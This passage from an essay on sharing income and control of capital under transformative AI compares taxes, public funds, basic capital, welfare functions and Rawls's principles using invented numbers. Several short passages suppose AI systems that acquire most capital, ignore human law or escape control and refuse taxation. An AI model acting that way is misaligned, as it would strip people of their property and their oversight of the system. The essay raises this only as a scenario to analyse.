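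That return has to cover both savers' reward for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year, and depreciation, which could be high because rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn at least 33% of its cost each year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

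Whether robots could clear this hurdle depends on how fast they can reproduce. A robot factory that produced its own value in output every two years would earn 50% a year and clear it, while one that took five years would earn 20% and fall short. Trammell and Patel expect returns in an automated economy to be many times today's, but they don't show that returns would stay high forever. Scarce land or energy could eventually hold returns down. That wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the owners of the land or energy would collect the income instead. Trammell and Patel expect all income to go to the owners of natural resources in the very long run, up from around 5% today.

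Whether capital receives all income or only a very high share of it may matter less than it seems for deciding how to share the gains. The richest 5% in Britain received 24% of all income in 1959. Meade's formula puts their share at about 54% if labour receives 25% of income, and at 66% if labour receives nothing. Albrecht's stopping point would therefore still produce most of the concentration that Trammell and Patel fear, if ownership stayed as unequal as it was in 1959.

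### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel conclude that limiting inequality would require a high, progressive and global tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would bear much of the tax. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 5% after tax. With a 50% tax, a machine has to earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds one that would earn 7%. With fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall until savers again earn 5% after tax. A global tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving capital abroad, but they could still consume their wealth instead of investing it.

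He sees a contradiction here. Capital's share can approach 100% only if people respond strongly to high returns by building more machines, but owners bear the tax only if they hardly respond to lower returns.

This is a good objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still live on wages. It is weaker against the arrangement as a whole because it ignores how the government spends the money. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi points out that transfers can raise what workers consume even if a tax lowers what they earn. Where nobody earns wages, the tax lowers output instead, which also shrinks the payments it funds. Trammell and Patel accept this loss, and think it would be larger than today because growth would depend on saving.

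The economist Tom Holden, whom thezvi cites, would tax consumption instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that in a simple model, a flat consumption tax with the revenue paid out equally would discourage neither saving nor investment. But ownership could keep concentrating, because owners would pay the tax only on what they spend. The choice of tax therefore depends on whether concentrated ownership is bad apart from its effect on what people can consume.

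All these forecasts assume that human property rights survive. thezvi thinks it is unwise to count on this, because very capable AIs might acquire most of the capital themselves or ignore human law.

### Why hardware becomes the bottleneck

The most systematic comparison of policies comes from Growiec and colleagues. They write output as *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)), where *K* is physical capital, *H* is human cognitive work and *AI* is AI software. The function *G* combines *H* and *AI* into a total supply of instructions, *S*. The function *F* combines these instructions with machines, such as robots and computers. Machines and instructions are complements, since neither produces anything without the other.

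They then consider three scenarios. If AI remains a tool that needs a human operator, human thinking limits output, and workers and owners of physical capital share the income. If AI can perform only some essential tasks alone, workers move into the others. Output rises much more than with tools alone, but workers become scarce relative to everything else, so labour still keeps a share of income in the long run. Labour's share falls to zero only if AI can do every essential task.

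The income would then go to owners of hardware rather than to the companies that make the AI, because a company can copy software onto every available computer but can't copy the computers. In an invented version of the model, output is 2*KS*/(*K* + *S*) and capital's share is *S*/(*K* + *S*). With 100 units each of machines (*K*) and instructions (*S*), output is 100 and capital's share is 50%. If better AI raises the supply of instructions to 900, output rises to 180 and capital's share to 90%. At 9,900 units, output is 198 and the share is 99%. Further instructions would add almost nothing, because output can't exceed 200 without more machines.

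AI software may earn a great deal before this bottleneck appears, but Growiec and colleagues expect its share of income to dwindle in every scenario. A tax on the use of AI models would therefore raise less and less relative to the economy, while a tax on computers and robots would raise more. In the model, the owners of the hardware can still collect nearly all the income even when AI is almost free. The gains would then be spread less widely than in a hopeful scenario Barr describes, where competition makes AI a cheap commodity and most people benefit.

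The result requires the supply of instructions to keep growing faster than the stock of machines. But in setting out their model, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that assumption would keep capital's share constant below 100%, because the share depends only on the ratio of instructions to machines. Their conclusion is most likely to hold if software can keep improving faster than people and robots can build hardware.

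Hardware must also be a hard limit on output. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) compares two cases as automation advances. When computing power caps output, the income of those who own it rises from about 446 units to 607. When a fixed stock of computing power is just one input among others, their income falls from about 64 to almost nothing. In that second case, sharing out the computers would barely raise anyone's income, and a government would have to find out what had become scarce instead.

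### Equal incomes from different ownership

Suppose hardware does collect nearly all the income. Growiec and colleagues find that UBC and a UBI funded by taxing capital can then produce the same incomes, provided that the UBI grows in line with capital income. Let *Y* be the economy's capital income, *N* the number of people and *s* the fraction of all capital that one person owns. If the government taxes capital income at rate *t* and divides the revenue equally, this person receives (1 − *t*)*sY* + *tY*/*N*. If it instead takes the fraction *t* of everyone's capital and divides that equally, the person owns (1 − *t*)*s* + *t*/*N* of the total. Multiplying this share by *Y* gives the same income.

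But ownership differs, as it did between the taxed and shared societies. Even at a tax rate of 100%, which makes incomes equal, a small group still owns every machine.

How equal incomes are depends on how well each scheme works in practice. A UBI needs a law that raises it as capital income grows, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that law. They could also hide income or move capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues speculate that these problems would be smaller under UBC, but warn that it would stop working if people could transfer their holdings.

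Growiec and colleagues also claim that a UBI by itself leaves inequality unchanged, so that only the tax behind it matters. This is true of absolute gaps but not of relative ones. If one person has 20 units and another has 180, and both receive 100 more from outside, the gap between them is still 160. But the richer person now has 2.3 times as much as the poorer, down from nine times, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2. They concede in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected", but this understates the effect of a payment this large. Their own measure of income inequality would also fall, because it divides each income by the average.

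### A running example

A new invented example makes it possible to compare principles on the same numbers. A society has 100 people, and 10 of them start out owning all the capital in equal amounts. All income comes from capital, so the 90 non-owners earn nothing by themselves. The Gini for capital is 0.9, close to the American figure for public stock. The society divides some fraction of its total income equally among all 100 people, and the owners keep the rest.

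It has three options, LOW, MIDDLE and HIGH, named after the fraction it shares. Sharing more lowers output, because owners who keep less of the return save and invest less.

| Option (invented figures) | Fraction shared | Total output | Income of each non-owner | Income of each owner | Gini for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 20% | 1,200 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 0.72 |
| MIDDLE | 50% | 1,000 | 5 | 55 | 0.45 |
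| HIGH | 80% | 700 | 5.6 | 19.6 | 0.18 |

Under MIDDLE, for example, the society divides 500 units into 100 payments of 5. The owners keep the other 500, or 50 each, and the payment brings each owner's income to 55. Moving from LOW to MIDDLE more than doubles a non-owner's income and reduces output by 200 units. Moving from MIDDLE to HIGH reduces it by another 300 and gives each non-owner only 0.6 more. The falls in output are assumptions, since nobody knows how strongly investment would respond in such an economy. If they were smaller, HIGH would look much better for the non-owners.

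The society can deliver MIDDLE in at least three ways. It can leave the capital with the 10 owners, tax their income at 50% and pay everyone a UBI of 5 units. It can put half the capital in a public fund that pays its returns to everyone equally. Or it can divide that half into 100 personal shareholdings, each earning 5 units.

| Way of delivering MIDDLE (invented figures) | Capital held by the 10 original owners | Capital held by the state | Capital held by the other 90 people | Income of each original owner | Income of each other person |
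|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and UBI | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55 | 5 |
| Public fund | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55 | 5 |
| Personal shares | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55 | 5 |

The original owners hold 55% under personal shares because they too receive an equal part of the capital the society divides. If every share carried a vote, they would keep a majority, whereas a public fund could block them.

The example assumes that output is 1,000 in all three cases, that the UBI keeps pace with capital income and that nobody sells their shares. If output doubled while the UBI stayed at 5 units, the other 90 people's share of total income would fall from 45% to 22.5%, whereas personal shares would pay them 10 units each without any new law. But as long as the assumptions hold, each person's income is the same under the tax, the fund and the shares. Any rule based only on incomes must therefore rank the three equally,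 whether it uses the total, the gaps between incomes or only the incomes of the people who have least.

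## Ranking by social welfare functions

A social welfare function combines everyone's well-being or income into one number, so that a society can rank its options. The main functions differ in how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone who has little.

### From the plain sum to the worst-off person

Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being and choose the option with the highest total. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim compare the two views using a case from Thomas Nagel, with numbers later added by Derek Parfit. A parent with one healthy child and one seriously ill child must move to either a city or a suburb. In the city, which offers treatment, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 and the ill child's 10. In the suburb, they would be 25 and 9. Utilitarians would choose the suburb, because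 its total is 34 and the city's is 30.

A prioritarian adjusts each person's well-being using a curve that rises more slowly at higher levels, then adds the results. The ranking can depend on how sharply the curve bends. Adding the square roots still favours the suburb, by 8 to 7.63. Adding −1/*w* for each child, where *w* is the child's well-being, narrowly favours the city, by −0.150 to −0.151. Maximin goes furthest, comparing only the worst-off person in each option, and favours the city by 10 to 9. Economists often associate maximin with Rawls, although his difference principle involves more than this formula.

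In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson popularised a formula that covers this whole range. Applied to incomes, it is

*E* = [average of *y*^(1 − *ε*)]^(1/(1 − *ε*))

where *y* is each person's income and *ε* is aversion to inequality. At *ε* = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so *E* is instead the geometric mean, the *N*th root of all *N* incomes multiplied together. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains, *E* is the income that, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution.

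When *ε* is 0, *E* is average income. Raising *ε* gives more weight to low incomes. If an owner has 11 times a non-owner's income, an extra unit of income for the non-owner counts 11 times as much as one for the owner at *ε* = 1, and 121 times as much at *ε* = 2. As *ε* grows without limit, *E* approaches the lowest income and the ranking becomes maximin.

People can choose the same *ε* for different reasons. One person may think the poor have a stronger moral claim. Another may be a utilitarian who has no view about equality but believes an extra unit of income does less good for someone already rich. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, this utilitarian will rank incomes exactly as Atkinson's formula does at *ε* = 1. Ranking by total income is therefore utilitarian only if a unit of income does everyone the same amount of good, which is implausible.

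### The running example

Applied to the 90 non-owners and 10 owners of the running example, the functions give these results:

| Option (invented figures) | Total income | *E* at *ε* = 0.5 | *E* at *ε* = 1 | *E* at *ε* = 2 | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 1,200 | 5.69 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 2.4 |
| MIDDLE | 1,000 | 7.58 | 6.35 | 5.50 | 5 |
| HIGH | 700 | 6.62 | 6.35 | 6.03 | 5.6 |

Ranking by total income puts LOW first, but a slight aversion to inequality (*ε* of about 0.2) is enough to put MIDDLE first. HIGH ranks first once *ε* rises just above 1, and it also ranks first under maximin.

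At *ε* = 1, MIDDLE leads HIGH by less than 0.01. Moving from MIDDLE to HIGH raises 90 incomes by 12% and cuts 10 incomes by 64%. On a logarithmic scale, a 64% loss counts about nine times as much as a 12% gain, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. If HIGH produced 701 units instead of 700, it would come first. The output figures are invented, so the near tie mainly shows that someone this averse to inequality would need very good estimates of how investors respond to taxes. Someone using maximin would need much less precise estimates, because maximin favours HIGH as long as HIGH produces more than 625 units.

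These functions use only incomes, so the three ways of delivering MIDDLE (the tax and UBI, the public fund, and the personal shares) all get the scores in MIDDLE's row and tie at every value of *ε*.

### Which taxes cost the least?

The running example assumes that sharing more lowers output, but whether it would depends on the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, look for the best taxes as AI takes over work. In their model, people start with different skills and amounts of capital. A government can tax wages, consumption or the return on capital, and it pays everyone the same transfer. It chooses the taxes that maximise the sum of well-being, counting everyone equally. An extra unit of consumption adds more to the well-being of someone who consumes little, so maximising the sum favours the poor.

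Capital is a starting condition in the model. It determines how much each person can afford to consume, but well-being in the model doesn't depend on who decides what the machines do.

Korinek and Lockwood divide capital's earnings into a normal return and rents. The normal return is the minimum investors need, allowing for risk, to make an investment. Rents are anything above that. Albrecht's machine, for example, has to earn 33% of its cost each year to be worth building. If it earns 50% because nobody can build a competing one, the extra 17 percentage points are rent. A government can tax rents without discouraging investment, since the investment would be worthwhile without them. Land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, unique datasets and monopolies can all earn rents. But rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

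A tax on the normal return discourages saving. If capital earns 5% a year, 100 units grow to 432 in 30 years, but to only 210 with a 50% tax on the return. The tax therefore penalises people who wait before consuming, which a constant tax on consumption doesn't do. With a 100% consumption tax, someone with 100 units of wealth can buy goods worth 50 units now, or goods worth half of whatever the wealth grows to later. The consumption tax works like a one-time 50% levy on existing wealth, plus a 50% tax on wages.

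Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and adjust the wage tax and transfers so that some people gain and nobody loses. The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that differences in their skills stay fixed. If borrowing is limited or those differences change, some people might lose.

Wage taxes, now the main source of revenue in rich countries, can raise less as labour's share of income falls. If a 1% rise in take-home pay leads people to work 0.5% more, Korinek and Lockwood's formula implies that wage taxes can raise at most 50% of output when capital receives a third of all income, but under 10% when capital receives nine tenths. Once nobody earns wages, a consumption tax no longer discourages anyone from working. In principle, the government could then raise it so high that everyone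 would consume nearly the same amount, regardless of wealth.

If the society in the running example could do this, then, leaving saving aside, it could keep LOW's output of 1,200 and give everyone 12 units. No function in the table would rank LOW, MIDDLE or HIGH above that result. Korinek and Lockwood don't expect governments to get that far, because people would evade a very high tax or produce more for themselves at home. If such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on the normal return, because a small one redistributes while doing little damage to saving at first.

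The policies that Growiec and colleagues favour include taxes on computers and robots to pay for a UBI. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax AI services when consumers buy them, and would be reluctant to tax the machines while people still do most of the consuming. They disagree largely because Growiec and colleagues track inequality and leave saving decisions mostly unspecified, while Korinek and Lockwood calculate how taxes change saving.

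Trammell and Patel worried that under a consumption tax, owners who don't spend can keep accumulating capital. In Korinek and Lockwood's model this does no harm, because unspent wealth gives its owner no well-being. Ten people could own every machine forever, and the outcome would still be ideal in the model if everyone consumed the same amount. The taxed society in the first invented example would therefore rank as high as the shared one.

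### Taxing AI that consumes for itself

A consumption tax on people raises little if people consume only a small part of output. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which an AI system owns all the capital and uses some of the output for its own purposes, such as expanding its infrastructure. People live on what the government takes from the AI's capital. The model could also describe a few human owners, in place of the AI, who already consume as much as they want.

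The government's problem resembles harvesting a growing forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. Let *τ* be the tax rate, and let *β* be how much next year's well-being counts relative to this year's. If each person's well-being is the logarithm of their consumption, the government should choose *τ* to maximise

ln *τ* + [*β*/(1 − *β*)] ln(1 − *τ*)

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share of the AI's resources, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best rate is 1 − *β*, or 4% if *β* is 0.96.

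This 4% applies to the AI's whole stock of resources after its own spending, so it is a much heavier tax than 4% of profits. If 100 units of capital become 120 in a year, the tax takes 4.8 units, almost a quarter of the gain. The rate also depends on the form of the well-being function. Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% in a variant where people are less willing to wait for future consumption, because rapid growth will make people richer later and they would rather have more now.

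### Why buy shares early?

Although Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes, they also support sovereign wealth funds and UBC before AI transforms the economy, partly as insurance. In an invented example, a government pays 100 units for shares that are equally likely to be worth 50, if AI progress stalls, or 150, if AI takes over most work. The government gains nothing on average, but it receives the 150 when wage taxes are failing and many people need support, and the 50 when most people still have jobs. Korinek and Lockwood make this argument informally, because their tax model doesn't include uncertainty.

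Their other reason is that a government that owns shares needs less revenue from taxes that discourage saving. A surprise levy on existing capital would be more efficient than taxing returns every year, but investors would fear another levy, and many people would call it expropriation. Korinek and Lockwood think that public shareholdings can achieve something similar without these problems.

Whether they can depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys them at the market price, investors have nothing to fear, but the price already includes the profits they expect, so the public gains only if AI does better than they expect. If it takes the shares without paying, as the Sanders bill would, investors may well expect it to do so again. The bill would confirm this fear by also taxing later share issues.

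Both reasons concern income, so a fund or a citizen with non-voting shares would get the same insurance, and the government would need to raise just as little in taxes. Korinek and Lockwood's case for spreading ownership therefore does not require changing who controls the capital.

### Taxes that leave nobody worse off

Under a welfare function, large gains for some people can outweigh losses for others. A more cautious test is whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. None of the three options in the running example is a Pareto improvement over another, because the owners lose whenever the society shares more.

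The test is more useful for comparing each option with life before AI. Suppose each non-owner used to have an income of 4 units and each owner 30. LOW would leave the non-owners worse off and HIGH would leave the owners worse off, so only MIDDLE passes. If each owner used to have 15 units instead, HIGH would pass too, and the test couldn't be used to choose between HIGH and MIDDLE. Because the test rejects any option that lowers anyone's income, however high that income was, it is attractive as a political compromise but doubtful as a standard of justice.

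Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, apply the test to a period when people still work and AI is itself something that workers build. Some workers do jobs that AI can also do. Their wage has to match the price of the AI that competes with them, so it falls as AI gets more productive. Workers who build AI, such as machine learning engineers, earn more. The wages of workers who neither compete with AI nor build it, including doctors and teachers, rise in line with output. The gap between builders and replaceable workers depends only on AI technology, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining would therefore put more people on the higher wage without narrowing the gap.

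Total output rises, so a tax on the builders can compensate the replaceable workers and still leave the builders better off than before. The table shows a simple case of the model with only these two groups, each starting with 100 units of income. It assumes that only builders' labour goes into making AI.

| AI productivity (start = 1; invented settings) | Replaceable workers earn | Builders earn | Tax on builders that keeps the others at 100 | Tax on builders that equalises incomes |
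|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The tax that only prevents losses rises and then falls, because the builders' income eventually grows much faster than the amount the others have lost. The tax that shares the gains equally keeps rising. A government that promises only that nobody will lose could therefore eventually cut taxes as AI improves, while one that promises equal shares would have to keep raising them. Both taxes pass the Pareto test in this case, so choosing between them requires a view about how much inequality matters.

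If one company controls AI production, it charges more and sells less, which slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but also reduces total output. Taxing only its profit wouldn't compensate those workers at first, because their losses begin as soon as firms adopt AI, while the profit starts from almost nothing. In one simulation, the profit covers the losses only once AI is nearly six times as productive as when adoption began. Until then, the government would have to tax the builders too. Windfall clauses, and any fund that relies on AI profits, could therefore pay out too late for the first people who lose their jobs. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would raise output enough for suitable transfers to make all workers better off than under the monopoly.

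These results assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. Jackson and Kanik suggest that the same logic extends to owners of computers, energy and land, who also gain when AI production needs what they own. The extension is safest for land, whose supply is fixed. People can build more computers, so taxing the normal return on them would discourage building, whereas the model's wage tax doesn't discourage work.

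The best policy can also switch from subsidising AI to taxing it while people still work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, use an equally weighted sum of well-being and find that a government should at first subsidise AI. Well-paid cognitive workers might choose to earn less so that they can collect the support meant for manual workers. AI narrows the pay gap, which makes this less tempting and redistribution cheaper. Once AI has lowered cognitive pay so far that cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs, the government should tax AI instead. Adding a UBI doesn't change either result.

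### Weinzierl's objection

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) argues that they leave out an important purpose of taxation. Taxing the owners of capital helps people accept the political and economic system as legitimate, and that legitimacy may be worth far more than the investment the tax discourages. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and company profits even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl expects the case for these taxes to be stronger when AI has made its owners enormously rich and everyone has plenty.

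The existence of these taxes is only weak evidence for his explanation. Governments may tax capital because they can't separate rents from normal returns, or because they can't raise consumption taxes any further, and Korinek and Lockwood's theory allows for both. But their model does leave out legitimacy. Its citizens care about consumption and work, and never refuse to obey a government or accept a tax.

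Weinzierl's other objection is that, at the stage where AI systems own the capital and humans no longer control them, they would have no obvious reason to let humans tax them. The model assumes that the AI takes the tax rate as given and plans around it. The objection is decisive against the 4% rate as a plan for living alongside AI that nobody can control. It is weaker if people own the capital, or if a government or charity runs the AI, and Korinek and Lockwood allow for both.

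Human owners might resist too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lobbying and political capture among the reasons to doubt AI taxes, since companies could weaken a tax while the government is still designing it. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government chooses constant tax rates and never has to win a vote to keep them. Whether the transfers would survive depends on power, which the model leaves out.

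Weinzierl's point about legitimacy supports taxing the machines' owners, which could satisfy people who mainly want the rich to pay their part. He doesn't conclude that citizens should own or direct the machines. He also doubts that a large UBI would help societies adjust to the loss of work, and suggests subsidising meaningful jobs instead. Korinek and Lockwood reply in a footnote that people should be free to choose whether to work, unless work brings benefits that workers overlook or that go to others, such as social connection or political stability.

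### Can a welfare function include control?

Adler and Norheim's framework starts from everything that affects a person's well-being, including health and leisure as well as income. Control could be included if having a say makes someone's life go better. The complaint that a small group has too much power is harder to include, because it concerns a whole society and might be valid even if nobody's life went worse. A function that ranks only by well-being would need a separate term or a constraint to account for that complaint.

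*Revisiting the Classical View of Benefit-Based Taxation* (Weinzierl 2014) already combines two principles in this way. A single parameter sets the balance between the utilitarian sum and the principle that people should pay tax according to what they gain from the state. A wide range of policies can then be optimal, including some that resemble existing ones. A similar parameter could balance income against control, but someone would have to justify its value, and existing tax systems provide little evidence of how much people would value a say over AI.

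The simplest way to include control is to treat votes as if they were income. Suppose that each percentage point of the votes is worth *m* units of income a year to whoever holds it, and that every share carries a vote. Under MIDDLE with a tax and UBI, the 90 non-owners have no votes, so each has 5 units. With personal shares, each also has half a percentage point of the votes, for a total of 5 + 0.5*m*. Maximin and Atkinson's formula therefore rank the shares above the UBI. The plain sum still ranks the two equally, because the votes always add up to 100%, which makes both totals 1,000 + 100*m*. To break this tie, the function must also give weight to how evenly control is spread, or assume that a person's first vote is worth more than their tenth.

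The value of *m* matters when non-owners must give up income to gain control. If the society could deliver HIGH only through a tax and MIDDLE only through shares, maximin would rank MIDDLE higher only if 5 + 0.5*m* exceeded 5.6 units, which requires *m* to be above 1.2. Half a percent of the votes would then have to be worth more than 12% of a non-owner's income, and nobody knows whether it is. The difference in price between a company's voting and non-voting shares is a poor guide, because it reflects what votes are worth to investors, not to citizens who want a say in how AI affects them.

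It also matters whether the function combines each person's income and control before comparing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people and two goods, which could be income and control. In one society, Ann has 1 unit of each good and Bob has 2 of each. In the other, Ann has 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second, while Bob has 2 of the first and 1 of the second. If inequality is measured separately for each good, it is the same in both societies, even though Ann has less of everything in the first. A measure that combines the goods for each person can reflect this difference. It is the better choice for AI, where the people with the highest incomes may also control the machines.

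Even then, counting votes can mismeasure control. If we credit each citizen with an equal part of the public fund's votes, every non-owner has 0.5% and every original owner has 5.5%, the same as with personal shares. Yet the 10 owners together have a majority under personal shares, while the public fund could block them. A useful measure would have to record who can change or stop a decision. It would also have to specify which decisions, since Meta can direct Hyperion's computers without controlling the venture that owns them.

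With a constraint, the society would not have to weigh control against income. It could reject every arrangement in which 10 people hold a majority of the votes, and rank the rest by income. Under MIDDLE, this would rule out the UBI and the personal shares but allow the public fund. Under HIGH, the original owners would keep only 28% of the votes with personal shares, so both the shares and the fund would be allowed. Maximin would still put HIGH first, but the society could no longer use a tax and UBI to achieve it.

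The drawback of a constraint is that it rejects an arrangement no matter how much income it would bring to the poor. It also needs a rule for whether the people who run a public fund count as a small group in control. Under HIGH, the fund would hold 80% of the votes, and a handful of managers would cast them, just as seven commissioners would under the Sanders bill. If the managers count, the fund also fails the constraint, and only personal shares pass. Whether they should count depends on how easily citizens can replace them.

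## Ranking by Rawls's principles

A welfare function includes who controls the machines only if somebody adds a term or a constraint for it. Rawls made limits on economic power part of his theory of justice, which he set out in 1971 and restated and corrected in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He asks which rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows how rich or talented they are or what religion they follow. Nobody could then shape the rules to suit themselves, so he regards the rules they would accept as fair.

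### The principles and what they distribute

Rawls thinks these people would accept the following requirements, in order of priority:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, freedom of association, the vote and the protection of the law. The political liberties must also have "fair value": people with similar gifts and motivation must have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their class.
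2. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of reaching any position, whatever their family's class. Rawls calls this fair equality of opportunity.
3. Any remaining inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This is the difference principle.

A society may not sacrifice a higher requirement to get more of a lower one. For example, it may not take the vote away from a group to stop it from blocking policies that raise growth. Rawls allows that a duty to meet basic needs may come before everything else, because people whose basic needs are unmet can't make use of their liberties.

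Rawls identifies the least advantaged by comparing people's primary goods, the things citizens need whatever they want to do with their lives. He lists the basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, the powers of offices and positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect (the features of institutions that give people a sense of their own worth). Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, also applies the difference principle to "economic powers and prerogatives" as well as to income and wealth. Someone who decides what a data centre computes has a power of this kind. But Rawls gives no formula for weighing such powers against income, so it is unclear how much extra income would make up for lacking them.

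### Where income maximin goes wrong

Rawls applies the difference principle only where the basic liberties and fair opportunities are already secure, and he warns against judging it on its own. Someone who reduces his theory to maximin on incomes ignores most of it. They would choose HIGH in the running example, and wouldn't care whether a tax and UBI, a public fund or personal shares delivered it.

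The higher requirements can change which option ranks first. Suppose the society could deliver HIGH only through a tax and UBI, and MIDDLE only through a public fund. Income maximin ranks HIGH first because its minimum income is 5.6 units, compared with 5 under MIDDLE. But with the UBI, 10 people own every machine. If this lets them dominate politics and the public fund would prevent it, Rawls's priorities favour MIDDLE, as long as 5 units cover basic needs. Like a constraint on a welfare function, this priority avoids the need to value votes in units of income.

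Taken literally, the priority would make the non-owners give up half their income for a slight gain in political equality, a drawback it also shares with a constraint. Rawls avoids the most extreme cases by asking only for "roughly" equal chances of influence, but he doesn't say how unequal they may be.

Making the UBI perfectly secure would not change Rawls's verdict, because control of the machines brings political power, and he considers very unequal political power unjust even if it never lowers anyone's income.

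### Why a generous welfare state is not enough

Rawls compares five kinds of society. He quickly rejects unregulated capitalism, because it doesn't try to secure fair opportunities or the fair value of political liberties, and one-party socialism with a planned economy, because it violates basic liberties. Welfare-state capitalism is a harder case. Private owners hold the productive capacity, and the state guarantees everyone a decent minimum. Rawls grants that this minimum may be generous, but objects that welfare-state capitalism lets "a small class" have a near monopoly of the means of production, and so control the economy and much of political life.

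Rawls also complains that welfare states do too little to equalise opportunity and have no principle limiting inequality above the minimum. He adds that people who depend on benefits for long periods may form a discouraged underclass that takes no part in politics. This last complaint is weaker against a UBI, because everyone receives it, including the people who own the machines, and because living on it would be normal in an economy where almost nobody could earn a wage. But the owners would still have a higher status than everyone else.

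Rawls accepts two alternatives, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. In a property-owning democracy, people own productive assets privately, but the law keeps assets and skills widely spread. It gives people capital and education at the beginning of each period, whereas a welfare state transfers income at the end to people who have done badly. In liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, firms compete in markets, and workers might elect their firms' managers. Rawls doesn't rank one system above the other, because he thinks the choice depends on a country's history and traditions.

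Concentrated ownership may also violate the difference principle. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays on property-owning democracy, Rawls thought that large fortunes give their owners more bargaining power, so incomes drift away from the pattern that most helps the least advantaged. Spreading capital can prevent this without constantly correcting people's incomes.

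Part of Rawls's case against the welfare state depends on how he defines it. He compares societies that work as their designers intended, and assumes that a society that doesn't aim at a value won't achieve it. Welfare-state capitalism, as he describes it, doesn't aim at fair value, but a society could pay a large UBI and also ban political donations, fund parties publicly and break up media empires. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, notes that he had earlier doubted that capitalist welfare states must fail on political liberty and opportunity, and cites Christian Schemmel's defence of the Nordic model. The dispute is then a factual one about whether laws could keep 10 people who own everything from dominating politics.

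National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* argues that Rawls was ill-informed about how the American economy works today. Even if this is right, it does little to support the case for a UBI in a fully automated economy, where ownership would be more concentrated and people could no longer strike.

### From Meade's automation to Rawls's property-owners

Rawls took the term "property-owning democracy" from a chapter title in Meade's 1964 book, in which Meade imagined automation leaving a few rich families and a mass of servants. The idea was therefore partly a response to automation before Rawls used it to describe a just society.

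Rawls also borrowed one of Meade's ways of keeping property spread out. Williamson and O'Neill (2009), in *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice*, describe it as a tax on gifts and inheritances that rises with the amount a person has already received over their lifetime. Someone who had already inherited a fortune would pay much more on the same legacy than someone receiving their first, so owners would have a reason to leave their wealth to people who had received little. But an inheritance tax works slowly, since most large fortunes change hands once in a generation, and ownership of AI could become concentrated much faster.

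Rawls counts education and trained skills as productive assets, and relies on spreading them as well as capital. Transformative AI would leave these skills with little market value, though they would still help people take part in politics. Owning capital would then have to provide nearly all the economic independence that Rawls expected from capital and skills together. In this respect, an automated economy is closer to Meade's original problem than to the society Rawls had in mind.

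Meade supported state ownership of capital as well as private shares. *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production* (Edmundson, 2014) notes that he saw an efficiency advantage in state ownership over equalising private holdings. In a later book, *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade proposed that the state own about half of the country's capital, leave private managers in charge, and pay the returns to citizens as a "social dividend". He called this topsy-turvy nationalisation because the state would receive the income without running the companies. Citizens would have a right to the income but almost no control over the capital, so the plan addresses Meade's worry about poverty better than it addresses Rawls's worry about power.

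### Ranking a UBI, a public fund and personal shares

HIGH gives each non-owner 5.6 units however the society delivers it, but the votes differ if every share carries one:

| Way of delivering HIGH (invented figures) | Votes of the 10 original owners | Votes of the state | Votes of the other 90 people | Closest of Rawls's regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and UBI | 100% | 0% | 0% | Welfare-state capitalism |
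| Public fund | 20% | 80% | 0% | Liberal socialism |
| Personal shares | 28% | 0% | 72% | Property-owning democracy |

The tax and UBI come last by Rawls's test because they rely on cash while a few people keep the machines. He would still accept cash payments, and he thinks a constitution should guarantee a minimum covering basic needs. Some people would need that minimum even with personal shares, because they might sell their shares or lose money on them. A constitutional guarantee would also make that part of a UBI harder for a legislature to cancel. Rawls would leave payments above the minimum to the legislature, because courts can't easily judge whether an economy is doing all it can for the least advantaged.

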